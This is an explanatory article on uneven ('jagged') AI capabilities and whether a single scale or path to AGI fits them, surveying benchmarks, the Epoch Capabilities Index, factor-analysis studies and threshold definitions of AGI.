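# Uneven AI capabilities and the idea of a single path to artificial general intelligence

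## What "jagged" capability means and what a single scale would require

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is jagged if it performs at or above expert level on some tasks but fails at others that most people find easy. The word comes up mostly in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though writers disagree about the exact definition. People often describe progress toward AGI as a single path, with each new model a little further along. A jagged system is hard to place on that path because it is ahead of people in some respects and behind them in others.

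GPT-6 Astra, one of the large models behind ChatGPT, is a recent example of uneven capability. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues gave the same model 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why a person has stopped running after a bus. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, got 53.6% right, the best result among 25 models. Twenty human annotators got 93.1% right under the same conditions.

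The human score of 93.1% is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. Reviewers dropped any question whose answer they did not unanimously agree on, and only 522 of 3,466 drafts passed the whole process. People would probably do worse at reading scenes in general. The selection does little to explain Astra's result, though, because the remaining questions have definite answers and the model missed nearly half of them.

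### Benchmarks, profiles and baselines

Both of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score also depends on how the tester runs the model, so it is hard to interpret without knowing those conditions. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains the test, measured 62.7% using its standard harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that surrounds the model, and this one lets the model carry notes forward.

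A capability profile lists a system's scores on separate abilities or tasks without combining them into a total. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing what to list. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short, with about ten to twenty headings, but it may leave out things that machines do and people don't. A list of practical skills is easier for users to interpret, but it can run to thousands of entries, and shortening it involves somewhat arbitrary choices. A list of the tasks people actually use AI for will always lag behind what the systems can do.

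How finely the list divides abilities also matters. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models still did not seem better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, he argued, their speed would have let them produce far more results (Gowers, 2026). He expected this assessment to become outdated quickly, but at the time, a profile with a single entry for "mathematics" would have hidden the unevenness.

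The human baseline is the set of scores that a specified group of people gets on the same tasks as the AI system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools as the system. Few benchmarks include a baseline like this.

With a baseline in hand, one can put every entry of a profile into the same unit. Morris and colleagues do so with a standard score:

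z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one very large strength does not outweigh everything else. Their worked example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On a mathematics competition exam it scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives z = 1.99, or about two standard deviations above the average. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives z = −1.02, or about one standard deviation below. However, the two tasks use different groups of people for comparison. The exam is open only to students who have done well in an earlier round. Ordinary adults would have scored much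 lower, which would have made the model's mathematical strength look larger.

Morris and colleagues define jaggedness by comparison with people. They count a system as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, even if its general level is far higher or lower. A model two standard deviations above the human average on every task would be perfectly smooth. Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people, never with one person, because individuals are uneven too. They also tie generality to what they call a system's capability floor, the level it reaches on its weakest ability. A system can have great strengths and still have a low floor.

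### Where the words come from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a version of the pattern in 1988. The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023, when Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues released the working paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They used "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that look about equally hard but are beyond its abilities.

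Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced the term "jagged intelligence" in a social media post on July 25, 2024. He gave the example of a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but could not correctly say whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied three minutes later with a link to it. Karpathy soon conceded, by the same account, that he might have come across the phrase before. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, correctly credits Karpathy with the two-word term but leaves out its likely source, the 2023 paper.

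The change of noun shifted the meaning a little. A frontier divides a set of tasks, and *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) still explains the term as a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do. Karpathy was also making a claim about minds. In the post that Metz quotes, he contrasted AI with the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. If that is true of people, a single scale suits them fairly well and is a problem only for machines.

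In April 2025, Mollick called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI" in a passage that Willison (2025) reprinted. Mollick considered the models superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they could be trusted. Mollick still used the phrase in November 2026, about a much stronger model, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026).

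The term "AGI" dates to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do almost any work that would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, recount that Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book put more weight on learning to solve problems that a system's makers had not foreseen, so the term has had at least two meanings almost from the start.

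### The experiment behind the "jagged frontier"

Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first completed a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

Roughly half of the consultants did 18 tasks that the researchers had judged to be inside the frontier. The tasks all concerned a new shoe for a neglected market and ranged from thinking up ideas to drafting publicity. Compared with the group without AI, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster, and gave answers that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants who had started below average improved on their own earlier scores by 43%, compared with 17% for those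 who had started above it.

The other half received a task from outside the frontier, which was to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion, which GPT-4 tended to miss. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it, depending on the condition. The paper reports an average drop of 19 percentage points.

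The experiment is good evidence that unevenness can mislead skilled people. It is weaker evidence about how uneven GPT-4 was, because the researchers tested only one task outside the frontier and had picked it to be outside. They also measured people working with a model, whereas most later writing on jaggedness concerns models on their own. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). GPT-4 was long out of date by then, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

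### Three claims in "a single path"

Someone who speaks of a single path to AGI may be making any of three claims:

- One quantity: there is something, call it general capability, of which any system has more than, less than or as much as any other.
- One order: abilities arrive in the same sequence in every system, so that what a system can do now tells you what it will be able to do next.
- One finishing line: some point separates the systems that are AGI from those that are not.

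A single underlying quantity, a fixed order of skills and a defined finishing line can each exist without the other two, as students of a foreign language show. Suppose hours of study explain most of the differences in students' marks for reading, speaking and writing. Then one quantity is worth measuring, but some students may speak before they can read while others do the reverse, and no mark has to be defined as fluency. Now suppose all students speak before they write, but among advanced students the good speakers are no more likely than the rest to write well. Everyone follows the same order, but there is still no single amount of "language" for ranking two advanced students, and no point at which they have finished. Finally, suppose a college awards a certificate for 60 marks in each of the three skills. That is a clear finishing line, even if students reach it by different routes and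 their marks in one skill are unrelated to their marks in another.

The claims are related. If one quantity determined every mark exactly, it would also determine the order in which skills appear, because a student would gain each skill on reaching the amount it requires. A looser, more plausible version relies on a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests but allows exceptions.

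The claim of one quantity also needs a way to get from a profile to a rank. Sometimes this is easy. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, and then it comes out at least level however one weighs the abilities. Guo and colleagues divide their questions into four domains, with these percentages of correct answers:

| | Time and cause | Space and physics | Social | Abstract |
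|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.2 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 |

Astra dominates Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, because it is ahead in three domains and level in the fourth. With equal weights, GPT-6.1 Sol leads Opus 5.5 by 46.2 to 44.8, but Opus 5.5 leads if abstract inference counts for more than about 36% of the total and the other domains share the rest equally. The scores do not determine which weights are right. The annotators dominate every model here, but they would no longer dominate Astra if the table had a column for research mathematics. A single scale for people and machines therefore requires a reason for the weights, which might come from the statistics of many tests or from the scale's purpose.

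A ranking also does not define the point at which a system counts as AGI. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

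In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Astra's successor as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, a weakness that had seemed resolved. This is one commentator's judgment, but if it is right, one ability can get worse while others improve, which would count against a fixed order.

Researchers and commentators have taken five main positions on uneven capability and AGI. Some hold that AI capability is roughly one quantity, and that a model's scores on different tests mostly reflect how much of it the model has. Others define AGI as a minimum level on every ability. A third position, close to Mollick's "Jagged AGI", is that an uneven system can already be general if its strengths are broad enough. A fourth is that generality is the ability to learn new tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI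 tests, told Metz that AI has many skills and no general intelligence, which fits this view. Finally, some think that all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialized, so "AGI" refers to nothing.

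## The view that AI capability is one quantity

People who treat AI capability as one quantity start from the observation that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the order on one test doesn't help predict the order on the other. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two tests was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

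The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is a good reason to think of capability as one thing. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities in AI models, a model's mathematics scores would predict its coding performance much less accurately than they do.

A combined score can also predict results that did not go into it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each model and compared the estimates with the models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability estimate accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Single benchmarks mostly accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath accounted for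 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

Hardly anyone defends the view in its strictest form. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, and chose to use one mainly for simplicity. The claim worth testing is that one number captures all but a small part of the differences between models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

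The work by Ho and colleagues is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the most developed attempt to put AI models on one scale. The index makes it possible to compare models released many years apart, which no single benchmark can do because benchmarks quickly go out of date. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. Two strong recent models would both get nearly full marks on an old test of common sense.

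Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the solution, which comes from educational testing. Examiners use a method called item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch's version, every AI model has a capability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The score rises toward 100% as capability increases and falls toward 0% as it decreases, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should get 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80%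 takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty and worse at separating the rest.

Capability is the only property of a model in the formula, so every model should reach 50% on the benchmarks in the same order, from easiest to hardest.

Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 27% on the harder one, so that benchmark is 10 points more difficult. Model B has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so it is 10 points more capable than Model A and should get about 73% on the easier one. In practice the slopes are unknown too, and scores are noisy, so Epoch estimates all the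 capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The original version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch leaves out release dates, developers and computing power, so a model does not score higher just for being newer or larger. In 2026 Epoch switched to Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model, because they better justify the estimates of uncertainty (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

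Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch therefore fixes two points by choice, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 169, for example, puts a model almost as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points was associated with a doubling of the time horizon.

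Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 169 on October 23, 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. By November, Hong put two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top. Gaps of one or two points between leading models mean little because the scores are uncertain. For o3, a much-tested OpenAI model from 2025, Epoch AI gave a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Larger gaps are easier to interpret, because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason through a problem at length before answering came out.

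A single overall score also misses differences between fields. Epoch calculates separate versions of the index for some fields, scaled so that a model with an overall score of 170 would be expected to score 170 in mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* used an earlier fit of the index and gave Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was behind Astra overall, at 164, but ahead in software engineering, at 167. The six points between Astra's two field scores correspond to about five months of progress at the recent pace. That difference is real but small compared with the difference between models two years apart.

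Epoch warns that highly specialized systems may get low scores on the index despite being very good in their own field. A Go program such as AlphaGo would have no sensible place on the scale because it could not answer any questions on most of these benchmarks. The index ranks general-purpose systems, and the correlations behind it also come from such systems. It has no entries for people, although a variant with four axes adds human baselines.

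### How statisticians look for a general factor

Researchers use two related methods to find out how many dimensions underlie a set of test scores. Both begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test.

Principal component analysis first rescales the scores so that every test has the same spread. It then finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. The next component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first. This continues until there are as many components as tests. Together, the components account for all the variance, a statistical measure of how much scores differ.

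If the tests are unrelated, each component gets about the same share of the variance. If all the tests agree perfectly, the first component gets everything. In between, there is a simple formula for the case in which every pair of k tests has the same correlation, r:

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average rank correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks and a first component that accounted for 79% of the variance. If every pair of 12 tests had a correlation of 0.79, the first component would account for 81%. A large first component therefore mostly restates the correlations and is not separate evidence for a general ability.

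Factor analysis makes the stronger assumption that each score is a weighted sum of one or more hidden factors, plus a remainder specific to that test that includes measurement error. A test's loading on a factor is the weight of that factor in the test's scores. Researchers often report each factor's percentage of only the variance that the tests share. A factor with 75% of the shared variance can account for much less than 75% of the total, so percentages from different studies are not always comparable.

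Researchers still have to decide how many components or factors to keep. The usual guide is the eigenvalue, which is a component's variance in units of one test's variance. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. This is lenient, because eigenvalues average exactly 1, so some components of a table of random numbers will always pass. Parallel analysis, which is stricter, generates many random tables of the same shape and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than that of the component of the same rank in nearly all of them.

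### What the studies of AI models found

Every study of this kind has found that AI models' scores on different tests mostly rise and fall together, and that one dimension dominates. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported this pattern in 2024 for 591 models on 12 tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had results for all five benchmarks in a core set.

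Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used data on 156 models and 10 benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhu used a July 6, 2026 snapshot of the same firm's leaderboard, which contained 421 usable configurations. One model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. The main results rest on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 19 reasoning and language tasks from a single benchmark, using models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models.

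Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it estimates missing scores from those of similar models.

| | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the leading dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | About 66% of all variance |
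| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Principal components | 79% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Factor analysis | 75% of shared variance |
| Kearns | Open models | 19 | Factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% of all variance |
| Epoch AI | Models with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Principal components | About 50% of all variance |

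For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40% to 60%. The choice of tests probably explains much of the gap between his 90% and Epoch's 50%. His five benchmarks are all written questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics or code, while Epoch's also include operating a computer, understanding video and playing games. One number describes models less well as the tests become more varied, which matters for any claim about general ability.

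Epoch also found a second component, though it was only just large enough to distinguish from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics for their general level. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest-scoring all came from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues had seen something similar in the scores that their single number did not predict. Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

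#### Why the number of factors varies

Studies have found different numbers of factors. In Zhu's data, both the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis gave one. In Kearns's data, parallel analysis gave five. Zhu also describes a 2023 paper led by Ryan Burnell, which found three factors in 29 models on 27 tasks, and a 2026 paper by Maimon and colleagues, which found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule together with a threshold for the total variance explained, and a looser rule keeps more factors. A set of 44 benchmarks can also contain more clusters of similar tests than a set of 10 or 12. The number of factors therefore depends partly on the models and partly on which tests the researchers chose and what rule they used to decide how many factors to keep.

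The shape of the curve that a researcher fits can change how dominant the leading factor appears. Kearns's 72% comes from a model in which scores rise in a straight line with ability. When he fitted an S-shaped curve, like the one in the Epoch index, and allowed the number of parameters, a measure of an AI model's size, to influence the factors, two large factors replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes this to separating size from capability. However, the S-shaped model gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, when he left size out, so the curve seems to be responsible. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect and raised the leading factor's share to 92%.

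In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by comparing several structures on the same data. They used more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They favored a structure with one general factor and an extra factor for each benchmark, which predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. But flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the extra factors do not correspond neatly to the skills that the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

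The ranking of the best models can depend heavily on how one calculates a single score. The general factor from that study agreed well with the leaderboard's own ranking overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Ranked by the general factor, about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. A single score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which of the best models is ahead.

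#### How well one number predicts

Zhu tested prediction directly by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting each model's score on it from the other 11. The test focused on four "economic" benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work, such as answering bank customers or completing tasks in a computer terminal. The plain average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in these results. Three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and the factors also helped on seven of the eight other benchmarks.

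The advantage appeared only with linear learners, which predict a score by adding up weighted inputs. Learners based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cutoffs, did better with the single average. They also made larger errors than the linear learners with either input, so Zhu gives them less weight. Used alone, the first of the three factors explained only 11% of the variation, so the first factor in a factor analysis won't necessarily predict as well as the average score does.

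These results are compatible with Zhu's finding that one factor is enough by the usual rules. A rule such as parallel analysis keeps a further dimension only if it is large enough to stand out from random numbers. The further dimensions in these models are too small for that, but they carry just enough useful information to improve predictions.

#### Whether the general factor is fading

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and measured the share of variance in scores on four benchmarks that the first component explained in each. It was 79% in the earliest period, 92% between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in mid-2024 and 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He reads the decline as a sign that models are becoming specialized.

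The four periods contain three, eight, seven and four models. Three models can produce at most two components, so the first component explains at least half of the variance whatever the scores are. Four models produce at most three, and one unusual model can change all the correlations. Krakauer says that his results are provisional and that he cannot confirm a second factor from four models. Some of his benchmarks were also nearly too easy by the last period. When every model scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the correlations fall even if nothing about the models' abilities has changed.

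He also ran the analysis by adding models one at a time without dropping the older ones. The first component's share on the same four benchmarks then never fell below 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. The evidence for a fall therefore comes almost entirely from the smallest groups, and a decline of about two percentage points is a more reasonable estimate for the models as a whole.

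Krakauer finds further signs of specialization in what remains after he removes the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks become negative, and the average is −0.24. Most of this effect comes from the method itself. His first component is close to a plain average of the five tests, so after it is removed, a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. If the remaining scores had equal spread on all five tests, the average correlation would be exactly −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53), but these figures again come from only 19 models.

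### Whether a general factor is a general ability

Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor that summarizes how scores vary together and one that exists inside the systems and causes the scores to vary together. Psychologists have argued about which kind applies to people since Charles Spearman described a general factor in 1904. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that such a factor needs no single cause. If each test drew on a random 73% of a large pool of small, unrelated skills, any two tests would share many skills. Their scores would have a correlation of about 0.73, Epoch's median for AI benchmarks, even though there was no general ability.

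Test scores also correlate across AI models for reasons that don't apply to groups of people. One is that later models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank models in a similar order if the sample runs from old models to new ones. Epoch makes this point about its own correlations, since some of its tests cover models from 2019 to 2025.

Several researchers have tried to remove this effect. Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from the scores of his 19 models, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu did much the same, and the leading factor's share of the shared variance fell from 75% to 60%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a large drop or with none. Kearns removed the effect of size instead, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general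 factor remained in all three studies.

The adjusted figures are not necessarily the true ones. Newer and larger models may do better on every test because they have more of some general ability, in which case adjusting for date or size removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Adjusting for date may also remove too little, because two models from the same month can have very different budgets, and the more expensive one will tend to be better at everything. Developers now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so outsiders can no longer adjust for it as Kearns did.

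Training data is another source of correlation. Large language models learn from overlapping collections of text, mostly from the internet. A model that absorbs more of this text will improve on every subject it covers, from chemistry to cooking, even if the model stores its knowledge of each one separately. Ilić and Gignac were cautious about their general factor for a similar reason. By Krakauer's account, they described it as achievement, meaning acquired knowledge, and found little evidence of the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

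Developers also choose which abilities to work on, and they know the benchmarks. Google's announcement of Gemini 3, for instance, included a table of 19 benchmark results. A company that wants to lead such a table has a reason to improve every result in it. If every large developer does this, models with more money and better engineers behind them will score higher on all the benchmarks.

Finally, the number of models in these studies can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are slightly altered copies or combinations of a few original models, so the entries are not independent pieces of evidence. Hardy and colleagues allowed for this in part of their analysis and still found a strong general factor, so copying alone does not explain it.

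### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

In its article on Claudiness, Epoch AI reduces the question to two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. All developers can do is raise this ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each of them.

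Mobile phones are an example of a contingent world. Across phones sold since 2005, camera quality, storage and screen resolution are strongly correlated, and a single "phone quality" factor would account for much of the variance. Yet a better camera does not improve the screen. The features are correlated because manufacturers upgrade all of them every year, and because expensive phones have the best of each.

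The history of AI has examples of both patterns. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. The early large language models look more like the deep world. They learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they beat specialized programs at many language tasks they had not been specifically trained to do.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic focused on making its models good at coding and acting as agents, and they did not become equally strong in advanced mathematics. If there were only one ability to raise, this difference should not appear. Epoch considers this weak evidence, partly because the second component is so small. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialized training data, such as simulated workplaces for a particular industry. Developers would have less reason to buy this data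 if training on one kind of task reliably improved all the others. But a company might buy it for a quick gain in one industry while its models also improved elsewhere.

Hardy and colleagues' results fit a mixture of the two. Model size had a strong and very stable effect on the general factor, but little effect on most of the factors for single benchmarks. The main exception was a broad test of academic knowledge, which gave larger models an additional advantage. Training a model to follow instructions greatly improved the instruction-following factor and seemed to harm the factor for a benchmark of reasoning about stories, although the estimate of harm was unstable. In these models, greater size mostly raised abilities together, while later training changed particular skills and may have improved some at the expense of others. The models are several generations old, and developers now rely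 much more on later training, so the balance may have shifted toward the contingent side.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a benchmark that tests an unusual skill no developer had trained for, with questions that were not in anyone's training data. In the deep world, models would rank in roughly the usual order on it, while in the contingent world their scores would have little to do with their general level. Epoch sees two obstacles to this test. Outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract more attention if the best models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect.

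Some existing tests come close. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use with patients and gave them to ten models. The models' combined scores had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which fits the deep explanation. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Neither figure is strong evidence, because ten models is a small sample. The correlation of 0.09, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

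The questions about everyday scenes from Guo and colleagues also measure an ability that few developers seem to have aimed for. GPT-6 Astra came first, as its place on the Epoch index would suggest, but Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same index score of 169, was about nine percentage points behind. A model's general level of capability seems to carry over in part to an unusual test, though two models are far too few to show how much.

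Developers are better able than outside researchers to determine which explanation is correct. They know what their models were trained on, and they can train a model on one kind of task and measure how its performance changes on all the others. Analyses of public scores cannot replace this experiment, because both explanations predict the same high correlations.

The two explanations lead to different expectations for a model with uneven abilities. If the deep explanation is right, the model's weak abilities will improve along with the rest, and a single scale will be a good predictor of its progress. If the contingent one is right, each weak ability will improve only when someone pays for the data and computing power to train it. Epoch doubts that there is any limit in principle to what developers can add this way. It therefore expects broad progress under either explanation, but under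 the contingent one, only as long as growth and investment continue to fund it.

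## The view that AGI is a minimum level on every ability

If AI abilities can improve separately, a high overall score does not guarantee competence at everything. Some researchers therefore define AGI as reaching a minimum level on every ability. This definition sets a common endpoint but not a single path to it, since abilities can reach the minimum in any order and one quantity need not explain all the scores.

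The idea is easiest to see on a graph with one axis for each ability, where a system's capability profile is a single point. The system is AGI if

xᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every ability i

where xᵢ is the system's level on an ability and tᵢ is the required level. With two abilities and a required level of 50 on each, AGI is the region at the top right of the graph. A system that scores 50 and 50 is inside the region. A system that scores 90 and 40 is outside, even though its average is higher. Systems can enter the region from different directions, and two systems inside it may have quite different strengths.

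Turning this view into a usable definition requires choosing the abilities, the required levels and the people who set them. Three groups of researchers have made different choices.

### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a framework called "Levels of AGI" after reviewing nine earlier definitions. They classify AI systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do. The examples in this version of their grid are from 2023:

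| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
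| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the Competent level much harder to reach than the average adult's level on any task that takes training.

The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and asking a person for help when needed. Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks because they did not want AGI to require a robot body. They also wanted a system to qualify once it had shown it could do the tasks, even if no one had deployed it.

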